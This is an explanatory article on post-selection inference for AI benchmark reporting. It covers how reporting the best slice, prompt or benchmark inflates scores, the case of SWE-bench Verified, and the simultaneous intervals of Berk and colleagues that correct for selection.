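# Reporting the best prompt or benchmark slice: post-selection corrections for AI capability evaluations

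## How reporting the best slice misleads

When developers release an AI model, they publish its scores on benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks that measure what a model can do. Customers, researchers and regulators use these scores to compare products. A developer usually has several scores to choose from, because the same model answers questions on many subjects, often under several wordings of the instructions. If the developer reports a result because it is the best, the published score tends to be too high and its margin of error too narrow. Statisticians study this problem as post-selection inference. One remedy, which Berk and colleagues worked out for regression in 2013, widens the margin enough to allow for any way of choosing from a list of options set before the results came in.

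### Scores, standard errors and intervals

An item is one question or task, scored from 0 to 1. The suite is the full set of items. A slice is a part of the suite whose score the developer reports separately, such as the chemistry questions or the questions in Korean. A prompt variant is one wording or configuration used to run the model on the items, such as "answer with a single letter" or "reason step by step, then answer".

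A model's score on 100 items is an estimate of its true score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats benchmark items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The true score is the model's average over that population. The observed score differs from it partly because the drawn items may be easier or harder than average, and partly because a model can answer the same question differently on a second run. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of items. A score of 60% on 100 items has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. Four times as many items would halve it.

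The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 50% to 70%. If the developer repeated the whole evaluation many times with new draws of items, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true score. Statisticians call this share the coverage. About 2.5% of the intervals would lie entirely above the true score, and about 2.5% entirely below it.

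The simple formula holds only if the items are independent. When several questions are about the same passage, the correct standard error can be much larger, and Miller found it to be three times as large on one reading test. The 95% also holds only if the developer chose to report this score before seeing it, which no formula can check.

### Fifty slices and one winner

Suppose a suite of 5,000 items is split by subject into 50 slices of 100, and the model's true score is 60% on every slice. The developer runs the suite and publishes the highest of the 50 slice scores.

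The 50 scores scatter around 60% with a standard error of 4.9 points, and roughly two thirds land between 55% and 65%. The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the centre, so the expected best score is 60 + 2.25 × 4.9, or about 71%. For a score of 71%, the textbook formula gives a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval from about 62% to 80%. The true score of 60% is outside that interval, even though the developer counted every answer correctly and applied the formula as given.

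This is the winner's curse, in which the highest observed score tends to exceed the winner's true score. A slice ranks first partly through luck, which doesn't reflect the model's ability. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about competing versions of a model. The expected value of the best of N estimates is strictly greater than that of a single estimate whenever N is at least two and the estimates vary.

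The best slice's 95% interval excludes the true accuracy of 60% whenever that slice has 70 or more correct answers, because only then is the interval's lower end above 60%. Any one slice has about a 2.5% chance of scoring that high. For the best slice's interval to contain the true accuracy, all 50 slices must score below 70. If the scores are independent, the probability of this is 0.975⁵⁰, or about 0.28, so the interval's actual coverage is about 28% instead of the nominal 95%. The interval could also fall entirely below 60%, but only if all 50 slices scored very low at once.

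The same arithmetic gives the damage for shorter and longer searches:

| Slices of 100 items, true score 60% | Expected best score | Coverage of the usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 95% |
| 2 | 62.8% | 95% |
| 5 | 65.7% | 88% |
| 10 | 67.5% | 78% |
| 20 | 69.1% | 60% |
| 50 | 71.0% | 28% |
| 100 | 72.3% | 8% |

With two slices, coverage hardly changes, because the interval for the higher-scoring slice is too high more often but almost never too low. Coverage falls quickly as more slices are added, and making each slice larger does not help. With 400 items in each of 50 slices, the expected best score drops to about 65.5%, which halves the exaggeration. But the interval is also half as wide, so it still covers the true score only 28% of the time.

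The example is severe because it assumes that all true scores are equal and that the measured scores are independent. If the model truly scored 90% on one slice and 60% on the rest, the 90% slice would win practically every time, so luck would have almost no effect on the choice and the usual interval would be about right. Independence fails when fifty prompt variants all run on the same 100 items. An easy set of items raises every variant's score, so the top score differs less from the rest. If all 50 scores were identical, coverage would be back at 95%. Most real searches fall between these cases.

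Singh and colleagues also tried the experiment on a live leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, which rates models by having visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous models. In March 2025 the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a developer who could withdraw the lower entry would still have gained from it. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. The researchers counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately before it released Llama 4. They could not see those versions' ratings, so outsiders cannot tell how many points Meta gained by choosing among them.

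### Choosing items, prompts and benchmarks

A candidate is any score that could have appeared in the announcement. The example has 50 candidates, or 500 if the developer also tries ten prompt variants on each slice. Readers of benchmark results tend to call every such search cherry-picking, a word that covers three different acts.

A developer can raise a model's score by choosing which benchmark items to count. Critics of machine-learning research call it "subset hacking" when a developer cuts a benchmark down until its own model wins, which can hardly happen by accident. Leaving items out can also be innocent. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, developers ran only 477 of that benchmark's 500 software-repair tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, because some tests needed network access or clashed with the installed software. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks and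 estimates that this would move one model's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The omission is harmless because the reason for it is unrelated to the model's answers. If a developer instead dropped 23 of the 500 tasks because its model had failed them, a score of 60% would become 63%. (OpenAI has since criticized the benchmark for a different reason, calling it increasingly contaminated and recommending a successor in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).)

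Choosing a prompt changes how the test items are presented to the model, but not the items themselves. "Prompt hacking" means picking the best prompting strategy after seeing the scores. An engineer can do this without bad intent, since trying out prompts is normal work. The chosen prompt can also be a real improvement that users may copy, so part of the higher score may be genuine. A retest on new items shows how much. Similar practices are "runtime hacking", which searches over settings such as the randomness of the model's answers, and "harness hacking", which searches over the software that runs and marks the test.

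The choice of grader alone can greatly change a benchmark result. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) collected 13 open models' responses to the harmful requests in five benchmarks, then graded every response with each benchmark's own automatic grader. On the requests from ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's grader classed 97% of the responses as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's grader classed about 12% of the same responses as unsafe. The gap comes from the graders' different definitions of "unsafe", not from luck. A developer who chose the grader after seeing the results would have far more room to improve the reported score than one who searched for a lucky slice.

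The third act is choosing which benchmarks to mention. Every published number may be an accurate score on a complete benchmark, but readers can still draw the wrong conclusion from the collection. Developers can choose easier tests ("benchmark hacking") or leave disappointing results unpublished (the "file drawer"). *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) compiled 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover 10.3% of the possible pairs of configuration and benchmark, or about 15 benchmarks per configuration. Many of the missing scores must have ordinary explanations, such as a benchmark that came out after the model or that tests something the model was never built for, but readers can't tell these from scores that were left out for other reasons.

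*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) demonstrates this problem with a deliberately worthless method for comparing time series, which discards the first quarter of each series and measures the distance between what remains. The method clearly beat the standard one on twenty datasets that the archive's maintainers had picked for the purpose, but not on the whole archive. An outsider who saw only those twenty could not have told whether they were chosen before or after the results were known.

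### How the choice of tasks changes the winner

*The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and recomputed the ranking for every subset of tasks. Across the 70 ways to pick four of the eight tasks, six different models came first, and the top three places had almost 60 different orderings. Many of the models were variants of one architecture with similar scores, which makes changes at the top more likely.

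*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) examined how many of 13 forecasting methods could be presented as the best by choosing datasets that favor them. Papers in the field typically use three to six datasets. With four well-chosen datasets, six of the 13 methods (46%) can rank first and 77% can reach the top three. With three datasets, the shares are 54% and 92%. Even with six, 77% can still reach the top three. These figures show what is possible with deliberate selection, but they don't measure how many authors have done it.

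Newer evidence on large language models supports the same conclusion. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) sorts the items of 54 benchmarks by subject and compares 15 open-weight models. Of the 105 model pairs, 31 (29.5%) change order between science items and items on art and sports. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, Mistral Small 3.1 ranks first on some summarization datasets and 27th on others. In the safety study by Khan and Hadfield-Menell, the safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across different combinations of requests and grader, but one mid-ranked finance model moved across nine of the 13 ranks.

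Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared the top 20 models on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, pair by pair, and measured how many subjects one would have to remove before the loser overtook the winner. In 35% of the pairs, removing a fifth of the subjects or fewer was enough. On LiveBench, another suite for language models, the share was 36%. The search looks for the most damaging removal, so the result is weak evidence about random changes to a benchmark, but it is a good model of someone who wants a particular winner. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that deleting 0.003% of the votes on Chatbot Arena can change which model comes first.

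Some of this movement reflects real differences between models. One model may be better at science and another at art, in which case both orderings are correct. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) finds, in data from human votes, that rankings shift with the length and topic of the question and that many apparent differences between models are too small to tell from noise. The 50-slice example isolates the noise by making every true score equal. A wider interval can account for that noise, but even the true score on art questions doesn't measure performance on the whole suite.

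A small selection of tasks can still rank models well. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, chose datasets by the characteristics of the data, without looking at any model's results. In time-series classification, five of the 112 datasets reproduced the full ranking with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. For recommender systems, their methods did little better than random selection. Even when a small subset preserves the overall order, it may not show which of two closely matched models is better. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) reports that a third of comparisons among models of 6 to 8 billion parameters involve accuracy gaps too small for such a subset to settle. Developers most want to announce a winner when models are close, and Oh found that MMLU rankings were most fragile among the top ten models.

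## Deciding what the reported score should estimate

Nobody can check an interval without knowing its target, the true quantity the score should estimate. When a developer publishes 71% for the best of 50 slices, readers may take it as the model's ability on that slice, on the whole suite, or on its strongest subject. These quantities usually differ, so an interval that is valid for one can be badly wrong for another.

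### Four possible targets

Let θ(j) be the true score of candidate j and X(j) its observed score. The search uses the observed scores to pick one candidate, J, so repeating the evaluation could produce a different J.

In the running example every θ(j) is 60%, so all sensible targets are equal. They differ as soon as one slice has a different true score. Suppose the model's true score is 70% on one slice and 60% on the other 49, and the developer again publishes the highest of the 50 observed scores.

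| Target | Formula | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| True score of the chosen slice | θ(J) | 70% or 60%, depending on which slice wins |
| True score on the whole suite | Σ n(j)θ(j) / N, with n(j) items in slice j and N in total | 60.2% |
| Highest true score among the candidates | max θ(j) | 70% |
| Expected true score of the whole search | E[θ(J)] | about 64% |

The 70% slice gets the highest score in only a little over four in ten searches, because at least one of the 49 ordinary slices often scores higher by chance. The last value is therefore about 64%.

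A customer who plans to use the model for the advertised subject, or to copy the advertised prompt, needs θ(J). Someone choosing a general-purpose model needs the suite score. The highest true score matters to people who ask what a model can do at its best, including those who test for dangerous abilities. The expected score of the search matters to a company that tunes a new prompt for every client and deploys the winner, because its results depend on how well its searches turn out on average. A method called SIREN estimates this expected score.

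The best observed score is, on average, too high for all four targets. The expected value of the highest X(j) is at least as large as the highest θ(j), and none of the other targets in the table exceeds the highest θ(j). In this example the developer would publish about 72% on average. The lower end of a valid interval for θ(J) is also a valid lower bound on the highest true score, so a lower end of 58% supports the claim that at least one candidate is that good. The upper end is not a valid upper bound on the highest true score, because a candidate that wasn't selected may have a higher true score than the one that was.

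### Each slice has its own true score

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid Post-Selection Inference*, faced the same question in regression, where an analyst predicts an outcome from several measured factors, called predictors, and estimates a coefficient for each. Analysts often try many combinations of predictors and keep one, which gives a submodel of the full equation. On one view, the full equation defines the real coefficients, and dropping a predictor means setting its coefficient to zero. Berk and colleagues instead adopt a "submodel view", in which every submodel has its own parameters and a dropped predictor has no coefficient.

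Their example is the purchase of a high-tech gadget. An equation with age alone might show that younger people are less likely to buy it, while one with age and income might show that younger people are more likely to buy it than older people with the same income. Both age coefficients can be correct because they measure different things. With ten predictors, each one appears in 512 submodels, so there can be as many as 5,120 different coefficients.

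Formally, the target of an estimate β̂(M) from submodel M is β(M) = E[β̂(M)], its average over repeated draws of the outcome data. This average can exist even if the submodel describes the world incorrectly. The equivalent target for slice j is θ(j) = E[X(j)]. Each slice, such as chemistry or Korean, therefore has its own true score, which is not a noisy measurement of the suite.

Berk and colleagues seek to guarantee that, over many repetitions, the intervals contain the parameters of whichever submodel the analyst chose. The guarantee does not cover anything the analyst dropped, and they advise exempting predictors of overriding interest from the selection. For benchmarks, this means that a valid interval for the winning slice gives no guarantee about the score on the whole suite. Even if a developer knew that the true score on one of 50 equal slices was 70%, the true score on the suite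 could be anywhere from 1.4% to 99.4%.

A developer who has run all 50 slices already has the suite score, so reporting it requires no further runs. With 5,000 items, the suite score has a standard error of 0.7 points, which needs no widening if the developer would have published the score regardless of the slice results.

A benchmark suite often has a special status because readers recognize its name and compare models by it. In regression, by contrast, Berk and colleagues argue that the full equation has no special status beyond being the store of available predictors. If a headline mentions only the benchmark, a developer can mislead readers even when the slice score is correct and its interval is valid.

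### Rules, lists and outcomes

A slice has a useful true score on new items only if someone can tell which new items belong to it. A rule such as "questions in Korean" makes this easy. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, also has rule-based slices. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), experienced programmers estimated how long each repair would take, which gave an easy slice of 196 tasks under 15 minutes and a hard slice of 45 tasks over an hour. The testing company Vals AI ran GPT-5 on all 500 tasks and reports 84% on repairs under 15 minutes, 26% on those taking one to four hours, and 69.0% overall. Each figure is a reasonable estimate for its own set of tasks, but the 84% would badly mislead a reader who wants the overall score.

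A list of item numbers, such as "items 17, 204 and 3,310", defines a true score over repeated runs on those items, but it gives no way to find a fourth item of the same kind. That isn't a problem if a random draw or a stated rule produced the list, but an auditor who receives only the numbers can't tell whether that was the case.

The worst way to define a slice is by the outcomes themselves. "The items the model got right" always scores 100%, and nobody can tell whether a new item belongs until the model has answered it. "The tasks it finished in time" and "the questions it did not refuse" are less obvious examples. They can be worth reporting as descriptions of a run, but the model's own behavior decides which items count, so two models would be scored on different items. A rule invented after reading the transcripts is a harder case, because it can be applied to new items but the observed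 answers have already shaped it.

Suppose the developer saves the items the model answered correctly as a fixed list and runs the model on them again. If the model has probability p(i) of answering item i correctly, its expected score on the rerun is roughly Σp(i)² / Σp(i). If every p(i) is 0.6, the expected score is 60%, and the original 100% on those items was due to luck. If the model always solves 60% of the full set and never solves the rest, it scores 100% again. That score is accurate for the selected items but doesn't predict how the model will do on others.

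### Fixed items or a population of items

Both reruns keep the items fixed, so the score varies only because the model's answers vary. *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) distinguishes the target for fixed items from the target for a population of items. For fixed items, the true score is the average of p(i) over those items. For a population, it is the average of p over all the items that the benchmark represents.

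The variance of a single run's score depends on whether the score estimates performance on the fixed items or on the population they come from. With n items and a true score θ, the usual formula for a population is θ(1 − θ)/n. For fixed items the variance is Σp(i)(1 − p(i))/n², where p(i) is the model's chance of solving item i. This is smaller whenever some items are harder for the model than others. In Ye's extreme case, the model always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every run then scores exactly 50%, so the score on the fixed benchmark has no error, but the usual formula still gives a positive variance. Ye cites an evaluation of repeated coding runs in which the usual interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones.

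This changes what the winner's curse means in the running example. If the model gives the same answer every time, and 71 of its 100 answers on the best slice are correct, 71% is its true score on those items. It becomes an overestimate when the developer claims it for the whole subject, because the model would score about 60% on new questions. If instead the model has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly, it would score about 60% even on a rerun of the same questions.

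Ye treats the fixed benchmark as the right target for reporting performance on a published test, for comparing two models on the same problems, or for auditing an item bank. A population is the right target when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. Most announcements make claims about the wider class, such as "the model is good at chemistry", so the running example uses the population target, as Miller does.

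*L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching ability, accounts for both kinds of chance. It treats its 1,000 tasks as a draw from a hypothetical population of language-education tasks and scores each one over three runs. The squared standard error is then B/n + W/(nk), where B is the variance between tasks, W is the variance between runs on the same task, n is the number of tasks and k is the number of runs per task. More runs shrink only the second term, so rerunning a small benchmark a hundred times gives a very precise score on those items but little more information about performance on others.

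A report should also state whether "the population" means new questions on the same subjects or subjects the benchmark never included. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) combined several benchmarks into one score and measured how much of its variance came from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. Using the same observed answers, the researchers found that MMLU's median share was 9.0% when they resampled individual questions and 86.7% when they resampled whole subjects. An error bar for new questions on the same 57 subjects can therefore be far too narrow for a claim about new subjects.

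### Choosing items without looking at the answers

Choosing which items to report doesn't always require a wider interval. Berk and colleagues note that in regression, a selection made without using the outcome variable doesn't invalidate the usual inference. Similarly, a developer who reports the Korean slice because the product is launching in Korea can use 1.96 standard errors, provided they would have chosen that slice whatever the scores were. The reported score then estimates performance on the Korean questions rather than the whole suite, and the developer has to say so in the announcement.

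The change of target can be large. To build SWE-bench Verified, 93 programmers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench for unclear descriptions and unfair tests, and OpenAI discarded 68.3% of them. It then kept as many of the remaining long tasks as possible and randomly chose others to bring the total to 500. OpenAI made these choices without using any model's score, but GPT-4o, with the best agent software tested, solved 33.2% of the new set compared with 16% of the original. A shift towards easier tasks could explain part of such a rise. OpenAI found that scores also rose within bands of equal difficulty, which fits its explanation that many discarded tasks had been impossible.

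An ordinary interval around 33.2% is fine for tasks like those in the new set, but it does not apply to software work in general. Epoch AI points out that the selected issues tend to be clearly written and have unambiguous solutions, unlike much of what engineers face.

Selecting tasks by another model's results is a borderline case. If a developer drops the tasks that an older model failed, the choice doesn't depend on chance variation in the new model's results, so the interval for the new model's score on the kind of task retained doesn't need to be widened. But the older model could do the retained tasks, so they are probably easier for the new model too.

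### GPT-5 on 477 of 500 tasks

GPT-5's result on SWE-bench Verified shows how much omitted tasks can matter. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives the model's score as 74.9% and names all 23 omitted tasks. It says in one place that the tasks' solutions "did not reliably pass on our infrastructure" and in another that the tasks could not run on that infrastructure.

A reader can bound the score on all 500 tasks without knowing the results on the missing ones. GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. (No whole number of tasks out of 477 gives 74.9%, so OpenAI probably averaged several runs.) If GPT-5 had failed all 23 omitted tasks, its full score would be 357/500, or 71.4%. If it had solved them all, its score would be 380/500, or 76.0%. In general, omitting m of N tasks leaves a range of possible full scores m/N wide, which is 4.6 percentage points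 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Epoch AI's subset and 2.2 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

These are worst cases. Epoch AI notes that models had solved 11 of its 16 excluded tasks in at least one earlier run with simple agent software, and it expects an effect far smaller than 3.2 points.

The bounds matter most for close comparisons. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* (2025) reports 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 on all 500 tasks. GPT-5 would fall below that only if it solved six or fewer of the 23 missing tasks. It could solve that few if the tasks really are broken on OpenAI's machines, but those failures would not reflect the model's ability.

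There is also good evidence that OpenAI did not leave out the 23 tasks to raise GPT-5's score. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the remaining 477 as a fixed subset used for all its SWE-bench runs. Anthropic had already mentioned a 477-task subset behind OpenAI's scores in May 2025, more than two months before GPT-5 came out. The matching count doesn't prove that the tasks were the same, but it makes it unlikely that OpenAI selected them based on GPT-5's answers. The omissions are therefore no reason to widen the usual interval of about 3.9 points on either side.

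The choice of prompt is harder to assess. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly, and says the same prompt did not help its older model o3. The reported score therefore estimates how GPT-5 performs with that prompt. OpenAI does not say how many other prompts it tried. Vals AI got 69.0% with a different prompt and simpler agent software. That score is below the 71.4% floor, so the missing tasks cannot explain the whole gap. Differences in test setup or variation between runs must account for the rest.

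Anthropic's announcement contains two further kinds of choice. Its general benchmark table shows the higher of each model's scores with and without extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Anthropic made this choice after seeing the results, although it also lists most of the lower scores. It separately reports 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 in a "high compute" setting, where the system makes several attempts at each task and an internal scoring model picks one without seeing the hidden tests. This second choice is part of the system, and someone with the same scoring model could repeat it on new tasks. The 80.2% therefore estimates the score of a larger system that includes the scoring model, and choosing among the attempts adds no winner's curse.

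### Flaws found only among the failures

OpenAI's later audit of SWE-bench Verified selected tasks very differently, covering the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was tests that required details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention.

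The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the audited tasks for being hard to pass. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the overall share would be 16.4%, but the audit can't show whether they were. In particular, a search among failures will rarely find tests lenient enough to accept wrong solutions, because models tend to pass those tasks.

Removing the flawed tasks and rescoring the model would therefore raise its score even if the flaws had nothing to do with its failures. Take an invented benchmark of 500 tasks, of which a model solves 300, or 60%. Suppose a fifth of the tasks it solves and a fifth of those it fails are flawed, which makes 60 flawed tasks among the successes and 40 among the failures.

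| Audit | Tasks removed | Solved / remaining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 / 500 | 60.0% |
| Failures only | 40 | 300 / 460 | 65.2% |
| All tasks | 100 | 240 / 400 | 60.0% |

The 5.2-point gain comes entirely from which tasks the auditor chose to examine. Each of the 40 deletions could be justified on its own, so the bias is hard to see in a list of removed tasks. In a fair audit, reviewers examine successes and failures by the same standard, ideally without seeing the results. A higher score after such an audit would be legitimate, for example if the test contained many impossible tasks that no model should lose points for.

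OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores rather than publish a rescored benchmark. It cited the flawed tests and signs that models had seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2, for instance, had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

In its next, broader audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to screen all 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement. Reviewers then looked for lenient tests as well as strict ones, and engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

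### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some tests measure abilities that developers would prefer their models to lack, such as help with building weapons or breaking into computer systems. A low score is then reassuring, so developers may be tempted to report the weakest slice. In the running example, the lowest of the 50 slice scores would be about 49% on average, as far below the true 60% as the best is above it. If a safety policy required extra precautions above 50%, a developer who reported only that slice could claim that the model was below the limit, even though the suite score would be above it.

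Evaluators deliberately search for the prompt and software that get the most out of a model, because someone who wants to misuse it will do the same. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the repair benchmark, ranged from 2.7% with an early software setup to 28.3% with a better one. OpenAI was then using SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act autonomously enough to pose a risk. An evaluator who stopped at the early setup would have missed most of the ability that the better one revealed.

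The target here is the highest true score over all the prompts an attacker could use, including those the evaluator never tried. Suppose an evaluator tests ten prompts, each on its own 100 items. The model's true score is 20% with every one of them, but it would be 35% with a prompt the evaluator didn't try. The standard error for each tested prompt is 4 points, so the best of the ten will score about 26% on average. That overestimates the winning prompt's true score and underestimates what an attacker could achieve.

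A post-selection interval can correct for luck in picking the best of the ten prompts, but its guarantee doesn't cover prompts outside that set. An evaluator who corrects the 26% to 20% and stops there has a more accurate score for the chosen prompt but a worse estimate of the danger. Testing each prompt on more items would not fix this, since only a broader search could find the prompt that reaches 35%.

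## Why one wider interval covers every way of choosing

Berk and colleagues make the interval wide enough for the worst choice anyone could make from the candidate set, so it is wide enough for every other choice too. An analyst can therefore correct a score for a lucky choice without knowing how the developer chose.

### The chosen error cannot exceed the largest error

The standardized error of a score is the number of standard errors by which it misses the true score:

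t(j) = (X(j) − θ(j)) / se(j)

Here se(j) is the standard error of candidate j's score. If a slice has a true score of 60%, an observed score of 71% and a standard error of 4.9 points, its standardized error is 2.2. An interval that extends K standard errors on either side of X(j) contains θ(j) exactly when |t(j)| is at most K.

Suppose the developer looks at all the scores and picks candidate J by any method whatever. Because J is one of the candidates, its error can't exceed the largest error among them:

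|t(J)| ≤ max |t(j)|

Berk and colleagues call this the "significant triviality bound". It holds in every single evaluation, however the scores turn out. They then define K as the smallest number for which

P(max |t(j)| ≤ K) ≥ 1 − α

where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. In at least 95% of evaluations, the largest error is therefore at most K. The chosen candidate's error is then at most K as well, so the interval X(J) ± K × se(J) contains θ(J). That is the whole proof.

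K depends only on the required coverage and on how the candidates' errors vary together, not on the selection rule. For 50 independent slices, K is about 3.3. This widens the interval around a best score of 71% from 62–80% to 56–86%, which now includes the true score of 60%.

Intervals built with this K are simultaneous, which means that all 50 contain their targets at once in at least 95% of evaluations. A developer can therefore report the five best slices instead of one, and the chance that all five intervals contain their targets is still at least 95%.

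Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie (2026) point out in *Post-selection inference for network structure* that the same intervals allow comparisons between candidates. The lowest plausible difference between two candidates is the lower end of the first interval minus the upper end of the second, and the highest is the upper end of the first minus the lower end of the second. In the running example, the best slice scores about 71%, with an interval of 56–86%, and the worst scores about 49%, with an interval of 33–65%. The interval for the 22-point difference runs from −9 to 53 points, which rightly includes zero. If two intervals don't overlap, the data support a real difference, but an overlap doesn't show that the true scores are equal.

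### Why nothing less works for every rule

Simultaneous coverage is enough to make an interval valid under every selection rule. Kuchibhotla, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression*, proved that it is also necessary. For benchmark slices, their theorem takes a list of candidates and an interval C(j) for each one. These two statements are then equivalent:

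- (a) For every selection rule that always picks from the list, P(θ(J) ∈ C(J)) ≥ 1 − α.
- (b) P(θ(j) ∈ C(j) for every j on the list) ≥ 1 − α.

Statement (b) implies (a) because whenever every interval contains its target, the chosen interval does too. The chosen interval therefore contains its target at least as often as all the intervals do at once.

To show that (a) implies (b), Kuchibhotla and colleagues construct a worst-case selection rule. It picks a candidate whose interval misses its target whenever one exists, and otherwise picks any candidate. The chosen interval therefore contains its target only when every interval does. Since (a) holds for every selection rule, including this one, the probability that every interval contains its target must be at least 1 − α.

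Kuchibhotla and colleagues remark that this proof does not use regression. It involves only a list of events and a choice from that list, so it applies to slices or prompt variants as well as to submodels. *Valid post-selection inference for penalized G-estimation* (2025) uses the same proof for a method of estimating treatment effects.

*Universal Inference* (Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, 2019) presents a similarly named method for a different problem. The method splits the data in two, estimates the unknown quantity from one half, and keeps every value whose likelihood on the other half is at least α times the estimate's. The resulting set contains the true value with probability at least 1 − α, even in statistical models where the usual approximations fail. Wasserman and colleagues call the method universal because it needs no regularity conditions and works with samples of any size.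 A developer who built such a set for each of 50 slices and reported only the best slice's set would still need to correct for the choice.

### Significance hunting

No developer could follow the worst-case selection rule in the proof, because it requires knowing the true scores. So a skeptic may reasonably doubt that anyone needs protection from it.

Berk and colleagues answer with a more realistic rule, which they call "significance hunting" or SPAR ("Single Predictor Adjusted Regression"). The analyst searches all submodels for the most significant coefficient and reports the submodel that contains it. Their formula picks the coefficient with the largest |t|, so the chosen error equals the largest error and the analyst needs the full K. The formula measures each estimated coefficient's distance from its true value. Real analysts don't know that value, so they measure the distance from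 zero instead. The two distances are the same when every true coefficient is zero, so in that case real analysts who hunt for significance also need the full K.

The benchmark equivalent is a developer who compares each slice score with a reference, such as a rival's result or the suite average, and reports the slice with the largest gap in standard errors, whether above or below the reference. Suppose the reference in the running example is 60%, the same as every true score. The slice with the largest gap is then the one with the largest error, and the developer finds it without knowing any true score. An interval built with K therefore covers the reported slice's true score exactly 95% of the time, and any smaller multiplier would cover it less than 95% of the time.

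A developer who reports only the highest-scoring slice needs slightly less protection, because a slice with a large downward error is never the one reported. If all 50 true scores are equal, the measured scores follow a bell curve and the standard errors are known, the interval for the highest score has coverage of about 97.5%. That is close to the worst case over all ways of choosing. Coverage is much further from the worst case when one slice is clearly the best.

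### What the guarantee requires of a benchmark

The most important condition is that the developer always chooses from a set of candidates fixed before seeing the scores. Kuchibhotla and colleagues give the example of an analyst who lists some predictors, looks at the data and then decides to also try products of those predictors. The guarantee does not cover the products. Likewise, a multiplier for 50 subjects does not cover "chemistry questions with diagrams" if the developer thought of that slice while reading the results.

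The list must include the candidates that lost, but commitments made in advance can shorten it. Berk and colleagues show that an analyst who settles on one predictor of interest, and searches only over which others to include, never needs a larger multiplier than the full search requires. Similarly, a developer who commits to chemistry before testing, and then searches over ten prompt variants, has ten candidates instead of 500.

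The interval remains valid whatever the choice is based on, as long as the chosen slice was on the list. Auerbach and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds if the analyst also uses outside data to choose. For example, a developer may pick a slice because a rival did badly on it, or because a customer asked about it after the results came in.

The other conditions concern K and the standard errors. Berk and colleagues assume errors that follow a bell curve and have equal variance, and an estimate of that variance that is independent of the estimated coefficients. Items marked right or wrong meet none of these assumptions exactly. Bachoc, Preinerstorfer and Steinberger (2016), in *Uniformly valid confidence intervals post-model-selection*, extend the method to errors with other distributions and unequal variances, and to outcomes that are always 0 or 1. They require that each estimate's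 error be a sum of independent terms that average zero, plus a remainder too small to matter. The error of a slice score has this form when the items are independent:

X(j) − θ(j) = Σ (x(i) − θ(j)) / n(j)

where x(i) is the score on item i and the sum runs over the n(j) items in the slice. Where questions share a passage, the analyst has to treat the passage with its questions as one unit.

The result of Bachoc and colleagues is also asymptotic: it holds as the data grow while the number of candidates stays fixed, so it is most reliable for large slices. With right-or-wrong items, the usual standard error is smaller for a score of 75% than for one of 60%, so a lucky score looks more precise than it is. In the running example, the best slice's interval has coverage of about 94% by exact count, instead of 97.5%. If the model answers all 100 items in a slice correctly, the estimated standard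 error is zero, and the interval has zero width whatever the multiplier. Bachoc and colleagues show that overestimating the variance does not harm coverage, so developers can safely adjust the estimate upward.

### Coverage is an average over winners

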